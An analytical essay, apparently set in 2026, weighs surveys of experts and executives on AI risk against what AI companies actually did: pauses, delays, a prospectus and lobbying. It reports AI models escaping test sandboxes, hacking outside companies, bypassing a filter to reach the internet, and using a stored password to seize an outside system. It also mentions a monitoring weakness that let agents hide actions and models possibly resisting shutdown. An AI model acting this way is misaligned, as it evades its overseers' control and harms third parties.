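Saeri and colleagues questioned the 272 specialists in their Delphi study in late 2025. Over three rounds, the specialists judged 24 kinds of risk, from loss of privacy to AI-enabled weapons, for the five years to late 2030. They considered one future in which governments and companies carried on as usual, and another in which both adopted practical safety measures.

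On average, the panel estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophe for 18 of the 24 risks if nothing changed. AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at cyberattacks, had the highest estimate among the risks the study listed as most severe, at 21.5%. Competition between developers or states, which gives them an incentive to release unsafe systems, tied with dangerous capabilities for overall severity, with a 16.6% chance of catastrophe. With safety measures in place, the average estimate stayed above 10% for only five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm.

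These figures support the risk claim, but the study defines catastrophe broadly, as more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or damage such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The botnet attack that Amodei fears would meet the financial threshold without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues warn that these thresholds may not be equally serious, and that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind. For comparison, they cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century at about 3%.

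The panel agreed more about whether harm would occur than about how large it would be. Its members gave substantial probability both to catastrophes and to much smaller harms. The 21.5% figure is an average with an uncertainty range of 16.9% to 26.4%, and individual experts' estimates could vary much more widely.

The panel gave the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable. This is an argument for rules, because a developer that doesn't bear most of the harm has less reason to prevent it. Zuckerberg would reply that liability makes the developer bear it. The specialists weren't asked to choose between rules and liability, or to say how fast AI should advance.

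Some panel members may work for organisations with a commercial interest in AI. Saeri and colleagues report the answers only in aggregate, so readers cannot separate the views of developers' staff from those of academics or officials.

### People who lead work on AI safety

"AI safety leaders" usually means people who run organisations or set priorities in the effort to reduce AI risk. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for such leaders, answered a survey and allowed the organisers to publish the results. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

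The median is two and a half times the 10% that AI researchers gave AI Impacts in December 2024. The organisers acknowledged that their respondents were selected for concern, which could easily explain the gap. Also, unlike the AI Impacts question, the summit's did not mention AI, and at least one respondent included nuclear war in the estimate.

Even in this group, estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. AI safety leaders are worried, but they disagree about how worried to be.

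Forty-three of the 59 respondents wanted more effort to stop people from using AI to seize lasting power, which is close to Zuckerberg's main fear. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards less effort on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, though those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more. The survey asked where additional effort should go, so a respondent could consider misaligned AI the greatest danger and still think it already gets enough attention.

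Some respondents answered after reading memos prepared for the meeting, several of which stressed human power grabs, so their answers may partly reflect what they had just read. Respondents could not vote for slowing AI down, and one asked for that to be a separate category.

### Executives who buy AI

Surveys of business executives are much more common, though most of the respondents run companies that use AI rather than build it. The best-known result comes from an invitation-only Yale University event in June 2023. Egan reported for CNN that 42% of 119 chief executives thought AI had the potential to destroy humanity in five to ten years. Fortune (2023) reported that 8% said this could happen within five years and 34% within ten, while 58% said it could never happen and that they were "not worried". The three answers total 100%, so a chief executive who thought the danger was real but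 30 years away apparently had no suitable option.

Journalists also worded the finding differently. Egan wrote that AI "has the potential" to destroy humanity, whereas in Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future*, the 42% "expected it might". Many people would accept the first wording, which is about what is possible, while thinking the chance tiny. More than 250 leaders from business, government and other fields attended the online event, and the 119 were not chosen to represent chief executives in general. A later Yale poll, of 70 executives in September 2025, covered tariffs, the Federal Reserve and health care, according to Axios' *Most CEOs say Trump policy has harmed their businesses, new survey finds* (2025), so it doesn't show whether opinions about AI had changed.

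The research firm Gartner polled 114 chief information officers, the executives in charge of their organisations' computer systems. The poll, *CIOs and AI fears*, is undated but quotes the extinction statement of May 2023. Asked about that statement, 67% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 20% disagreed. But when asked how concerned they were about AI as an existential threat, 72% said slightly or moderately and 19% said not at all, leaving only about 9% who were more than moderately concerned.

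At least 58% of these officers therefore endorsed the statement while being at most moderately concerned about the threat. These positions are consistent, since even an unlikely extinction may deserve attention. So an AI leader's signature on the same statement doesn't show how worried that leader is.

In *American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2025), Just Capital, a nonprofit that studies corporate behaviour, asked 111 executives to rank five safety risks. Disinformation came first or second for 65% of them, and loss of control for 21%. Like the researchers in the London survey, they were mainly concerned with misuse. At least 79% supported government policies against misinformation, even if such policies slowed innovation or raised costs. This is support for regulating AI, but hardly for Amodei's proposed rules on training and testing frontier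 models.

Just Capital's *American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2026) repeated a question about what share of their AI investment, excluding infrastructure, companies should spend on safety. Of 105 executives surveyed in April 2026, 54% thought up to 5% was appropriate. Most investors (56%) and members of the public (59%) wanted more than 5%. The public sample excluded people who neither used AI nor had any interest in it, so the figure for all Americans could differ.

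The 2025 report says that executives "plan" to spend between 1% and 5%, but its chart describes the question as what companies *should* spend, which makes the range an opinion rather than a spending plan. The text also doesn't say how many chose that range. Executives may have taken "safety" to include ordinary work such as data security. When a head of technology at a medical device maker told Just Capital that safety investment was growing, the example was securing the company's data, which is very different from the alignment research a frontier developer funds.

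The bankers and investors in the Reuters round-up talked mostly about the economy. Larry Fink of BlackRock said a moratorium on building data centres would cause a recession. Jane Fraser of Citigroup said there was not enough computing power, and Charles Scharf of Wells Fargo thought the benefits of AI investment had so far outweighed its drawbacks. David Solomon of Goldman Sachs was more guarded and said nobody knew how the need for capital and computing power would develop. Scharf, Fraser and Solomon were speaking to financial analysts about their banks' results, so the fact that they didn't mention catastrophe is not evidence that they dismiss the risk. Fink's warning applies to a halt in data centre construction, which Amodei and Altman have not proposed.

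### What executives outside the AI industry can know

Executives who buy AI see things its developers may not: how often it makes costly mistakes in real work, how long staff take to adopt it and which rules would be expensive to follow. Their evidence is therefore useful for judging how much a slowdown in adoption would cost. But they don't usually see unreleased models or the results of private safety tests, and running a business doesn't give them special insight into alignment.

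Associations Now's *A Path for CEOs on AI* (2026) describes a Boston Consulting Group survey in which almost 40% of chief executives said their boards lacked an "informed view" of AI. It also describes a survey by the software company Dataiku in which 57% of chief executives thought an AI failure could cause a crisis that damaged their brand or customers' trust. "Risk" in these surveys often means a failed product or a data leak.

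According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *CEO and C-Suite ESG Priorities for 2026*, 30.3% of surveyed chief executives named AI as a risk, more than named any other societal, demographic or technological risk. Their concerns included uneven returns, missing skills and changing regulation, so some of them may have been worried that AI would advance too slowly in their own companies.

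Executives whose companies have gained little from AI might wrongly conclude that the technology is too weak to be dangerous. In a KPMG survey of 400 chief executives in October 2026, nearly four in five said AI would remain a top investment priority for the next three years, but only 9% said current models had transformed their organisation, according to Marketplace's *America's CEOs are spending big on AI, new KPMG survey finds* (2026). Tim Walsh, who heads KPMG in the United States, attributed the slow returns to untidy data and old business processes. A very capable model could still be of little use to a company with those problems, but an attacker would not have to fix them before using it.

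None of these surveys asked outright whether AI capabilities should advance more slowly than they could:

| Survey | Who answered | Main question | Claims it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | 51 of 92 invited specialists, 25 of them from AI developers | Which safety practices should developers follow? | Act-now; slow-down only under certain conditions |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | 272 specialists in AI risk | How severe are 24 risks, and who is responsible? | Risk; rules indirectly |
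| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 attendees working on existential risk | How likely is extinction or disempowerment, and where should effort go? | Risk; act-now |
| Yale, June 2023 | 119 chief executives at an invitation-only event | Could AI destroy humanity within five or ten years? | Risk |
| Gartner, after May 2023 | 114 chief information officers | Should reducing the risk of extinction be a global priority? | Risk; act-now in part |
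| Just Capital, autumn 2025 | 111 executives | Which risks matter most, and which policies should governments adopt? | Rules, mainly on misinformation |
| Just Capital, April 2026 | 105 executives | How much should companies spend on AI safety? | Act-now in part |
| KPMG, October 2026 | 400 chief executives | Is AI a top investment priority? | None |

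## Whether companies' actions match their warnings

No survey has asked the heads of AI companies how much time or money they would give up to make AI safer, but their companies' conduct in 2026 gives some idea. An act is better evidence than an essay if the company gave up time or money for it, if outsiders can confirm it, and if a company that didn't believe in the danger would have acted differently. Many acts don't meet the last condition, because a company with no fear of losing control of AI might still delay a model over worries about lawsuits, customers or stolen trade secrets.

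### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). It used the time to tighten network controls and monitoring. It then resumed smaller-scale work, but until 28 August it held back its largest run of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

The next pause began on 20 September, after an internal OpenAI model that was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog bypassed a filter and consulted a chatbot on the internet. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but an automatic stop failed and the run went on for more than two hours. OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models for 11 days.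 During that time it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*).

These steps were probably expensive. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But outsiders can't see a training run stop, although they can see that a product hasn't gone on sale, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. In a pilot review earlier in the year, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched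 every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

A company that wasn't worried about catastrophe would probably have paused too. Any business whose software had broken into other companies' systems would want to stop before it happened again, even if only for legal reasons. Huang, who scorns talk of doomsday, tells companies to do this. A company with little fear of catastrophe could also have halted GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that ignores the limits on its authority is hard to sell.

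OpenAI's decision on 7 August to slow the release of an earlier model, Astra, is somewhat better evidence. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI was worried about what it might be able to do in cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had slowed one of its own models for that reason before. OpenAI acted before Astra had done any harm, although acting so soon after the breach also protected the company from a second scandal.

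Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the temporary slowdowns a good first step but told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Adler co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, one of the nonprofits behind the employees' letter, so he was arguing for his own cause. Still, a pause that a company can start and end at will does little to reassure its competitors.

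### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by then (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). Because no incident prompted it, the delay is harder to explain as damage control than OpenAI's pauses.

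In its share prospectus a month earlier, Anthropic had given investors a narrower reason for the delay: protecting its model weights and intellectual property from theft (NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*). Anyone who copies the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has the model. Preventing theft can prevent a catastrophe, but a company that thought AI harmless would also want to protect its weights. The alignment work that Amodei added as a reason in November is a better sign of fear, though outsiders can't tell how much of the delay it accounts for.

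Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so if that share held, recent models brought in about $6 billion every six weeks. The delay should cost far less than that because customers can keep buying the existing models, but it could still be expensive if a competitor releases its next model first.

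Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside the company would know a delay took place. Nobody outside saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to start. The statement to investors makes a delay likely, but a training run can slip for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or unfinished software, and a company could describe that as caution. Embedded evaluators could resolve the question by checking the old schedule, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some.

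The same doubt applies to Anthropic's new 14-day rule. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which work is exempt and that nobody has promised to check its records. Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

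The rule could still have some effect. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If all three counted as advancing the frontier, the rule would have kept the newest model out of capability research for six weeks in those four months. Researchers could have used the previous model instead, so they would have lost less than six weeks of work. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would hold the company back much more.

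Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which critics take as a sign that the delay cost it nothing. Tech Trenches writes that the market "did not read six weeks as a cost". The price is a poor guide here, partly because of the index funds' forced purchases. The Business Times described the rise as a rebound from a slide the week before, and mentioned a report that Anthropic was about to announce something on encryption. Investors had also known since the prospectus that Anthropic was delaying a model, so much of the cost may already have been in the price.

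Amodei also points to older sacrifices. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic, which then had about 50 employees, had just trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude. Amodei delayed its release for more safety testing because he feared starting a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* says the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei told the magazine, "I suspect it was the right thing to do." However, a sacrifice shows conviction only to the extent that the person expected a loss, and in 2022 hardly anyone foresaw how popular a chatbot would be.

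Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back Claude Mythos from February to June and had probably lost much of a lead of several months. That is a large sacrifice if he is right about the lead, which outsiders can't measure. The precaution also didn't fully work, because an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to get into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

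The most public sacrifice came in Anthropic's dispute with the US military. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anyone can verify the dispute in court records, and few companies would pick such a fight for publicity. But it concerned what people may do with AI, so it is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would slow down to keep control of its models.

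### What a prospectus can prove

Anthropic filed a 335-page prospectus on 26 October, and 93 of those pages cover risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models might resist being shut down, and that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them. It also said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

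The State of AI, a publication on the industry, argues that talking about existential risk had little downside for Anthropic for five years and helped its brand, whereas a prospectus is a legal statement to people deciding whether to buy shares. American law lets buyers sue if a prospectus contains an important falsehood or omits an important risk.

An investor can sue a company that failed to mention a danger, but would find it hard to win damages for a warning that turned out to be too gloomy. Even if Anthropic's managers privately thought the idea of human extinction was absurd, they would have a good legal reason to list it after discussing it in public for years. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The sentence about humanity is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic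 believes, and the number of pages is even weaker evidence.

Statements of fact are different, because a false one would hurt the company. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had escaped their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. NDTV reports that one of them, an early version still working on an impossible task, found a stored password, took over an outside company's system as administrator and opened somebody's personal data. Anthropic then suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning. These admissions give investors specific reasons to worry that a sales pitch would leave out, though they don't prove that a catastrophe is likely.

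Journalists found the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus extraordinary, but Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds them timid. He complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as a routine engineering problem. He thinks it wanted to sound like a normal business. If so, the prospectus is evidence against the theory that Anthropic uses fear to sell itself, since this was its best chance to do that.

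Anthropic's business plan is harder to reconcile with the warnings. Mowshowitz reads its core plan as "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get there. Amodei wants the law to limit that process. Anthropic also told investors in a draft that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A company could honestly hold both positions if it wanted everyone to slow down and meant to keep up until they did, but in practice it keeps racing as long as there is no law.

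Anthropic's explanation is that safety research needs powerful models to study. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* calls this the central paradox of the offering, because more powerful models are more likely to behave in unexpected ways. The share of computing power a company gives to safety is a rough check on whether its actions match its warnings. Anthropic said that safety work received 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July. The company chose the week, and it did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft.

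### The withdrawn promise

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It dropped this promise in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages risk. Its stated reason was that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to put safety measures in place and the others did not. It also wrote that it had always intended the policy as "a living document", and that risks now depended on many developers. Much of the new version consists of recommendations for the whole industry. In June the company said it would pause only if its competitors verifiably did so too.

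Anthropic's withdrawal of the promise is public, so anyone can verify it, but it is less clear what the company believes. An unworried company would have dropped the promise once it became hard to keep, but a frightened one might have done the same if it thought pausing alone would make matters worse. Whatever a company's motives, a commitment gives the public little protection if the company can delete it before having to keep it, which supports the rules claim.

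The argument that pausing hands the lead to a competitor works only if that competitor is close behind, is less careful, and would not slow down in response. Competitors are often close behind. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause and ten days after Amodei had asked the industry to slow down. The launch was probably planned well before OpenAI's model misbehaved, but it shows how little competitors wait for each other.

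Even so, OpenAI paused twice without dropping out of the race, and Anthropic delayed its next model alone, which is more than its own policy required. A pause of a few weeks doesn't automatically give competitors the lead. The risk of losing the lead is a much more convincing argument against the year or two of slower progress that Amodei would like, but a company can't use it to excuse every failure to act before then.

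Critics also often fault Anthropic for continuing to release models. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares started trading. But Amodei asked for slower growth in what the best models can do, and never said that companies should stop selling the ones they have. The speed of that growth, which outsiders measured in November, is a better test of his sincerity than new releases.

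### Twice the speed

From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. On 5 November it reported that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that a faster increase in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI, though it was very unsure of that number. It also found that AI still mostly assisted the company's researchers instead of working alone.

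The measurement has weak points. Anthropic's index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real progress. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees guessed that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the report, and it removed most of what METR found most informative.

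Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would have given other developers "a roadmap" to go faster. This reasoning is equally consistent with fearing a race and with wanting to protect a trade secret.

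Opening its records to METR still counts in Anthropic's favour, because METR is willing to criticise the company in public. In May, METR concluded that one section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR (2026)). That criticism also eases the worry that evaluators with ties to Anthropic will be lenient. But the November report was less of a sacrifice than it looks, because it appeared two weeks before the share sale, and investors may like to hear that a company is improving its product twice as fast.

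The finding makes the six-week delay look small. At double speed, a year brings two years of progress at the old rate. If all progress stopped for six weeks, the year would still bring about 1.8 years' worth, and pretraining is only one part of the work. To return to its old pace through delays alone, Anthropic would have to stop all progress for half of every year. But METR was measuring a trend that began long before Amodei's September essay, so its report can't show whether he has changed course since. A second measurement in 2027 would be a much fairer test.

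Anthropic may also have crossed a threshold it set in its own policy, for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote that the company seemed to have crossed it already. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against its policy, but Anthropic still judges its own compliance, and no outsider has the final say.

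Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives, had joined Anthropic that year because of its reputation for safety. According to The State of AI, he told *The Wall Street Journal* that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. He was at the company for only a few months, but his account fits the record better than either extreme. Anthropic sometimes accepts a disadvantage for the sake of caution, but it is also racing. Mowshowitz similarly concludes that it sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment and sometimes doesn't. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, whose extinction statement Amodei signed in 2023, judges the company more harshly and has declared that it is not a safe developer.

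### Meta, Google and Nvidia

Meta delayed its Muse model for several months, longer than Anthropic's six-week delay. Outsiders have only each company's word for why it delayed. A company unworried about advanced AI could easily have done the same, and Zuckerberg would agree, since he believes that trustworthy models sell better. His conduct matches what he says, but it doesn't show that every company would be as patient.

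| Delay | Length | What outsiders can confirm | Would an unworried company have done it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause, August | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Little beyond OpenAI's account | Probably, after the breach |
| OpenAI's training pause, September | 11 days | Little beyond OpenAI's account | Probably, after another escape |
| OpenAI's halt to GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | That the rollout stopped | Quite possibly, as the model was hard to control |
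| Anthropic's restriction of Mythos | February to June | When customers got access, but not the lead it lost | Possibly, if scarcity helped to sell it |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | That it told investors of a delay | Possibly, to prevent theft |
| Meta's delay of Muse | Several months | Little beyond Meta's account | Probably, if trust sells |

Companies can also be compared on disclosure, where a supporter of pacing did badly. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Hassabis, who leads the company's AI work, had backed Amodei's essay days earlier. Anthropic reported its own break-ins in July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs. Meta said in August that Muse had hacked another company because of a mistake in a test's set-up.

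Nvidia's conduct is harder to interpret because its opinions match its commercial interests. Huang has argued for years against limits on selling chips to China, and in May 2025 he called them a failure. Anthropic and OpenAI support three bills that would tighten the limits by tracking exported chips, restricting sales of chipmaking equipment and banning sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Nvidia would lose customers under these bills, while Anthropic and OpenAI, which don't sell chips, would gain a lead over Chinese rivals. Each of the three companies would probably take its present position whether or not AI was dangerous, so none deserves much credit or blame for it.

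### Lobbying and campaign money

Political spending ought to be good evidence, because it costs money and American law makes much of it public. In August 2025, a group called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates who prefer light national rules for AI over separate state laws. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who donated as an individual. Meta set up its own political committees that year, with tens of millions of dollars to support state candidates friendly to the industry. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

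Brockman's part in Leading the Future is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that AI leaders agree on caution. Fifteen months after the group began, he and Altman published their essay calling for limits on superintelligence. He may have changed his mind, or he may want national standards and object only to the state laws. His future donations will be better evidence than the essay. Anthropic's $20 million is a large political gift but a tiny fraction of the roughly $131 billion the company held in cash and short-term investments in June. Critics who suspect it of wanting rules that handicap rivals would expect it to give the money anyway.

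Companies also lobby by signing open letters. In July 2026 Nvidia and Microsoft led a letter asking the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, and nearly every large technology company signed. The AI Daily Brief reports that OpenAI joined after a short delay and Anthropic did not. Within days OpenAI also endorsed the employees' letter about slowing down. The two requests are in tension because nobody can slow down or recall a model that anyone may download, but they don't strictly conflict, and OpenAI didn't have to choose between them.

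Anthropic's record in Congress is mixed as well. Critics said its draft bill would have overridden parts of SB 53, a California safety law that Anthropic had endorsed the year before. In his November essay, Amodei backed the three export bills, but Tech Trenches points out that he named no bill, sponsor or committee for the speed limit that would bind Anthropic itself.
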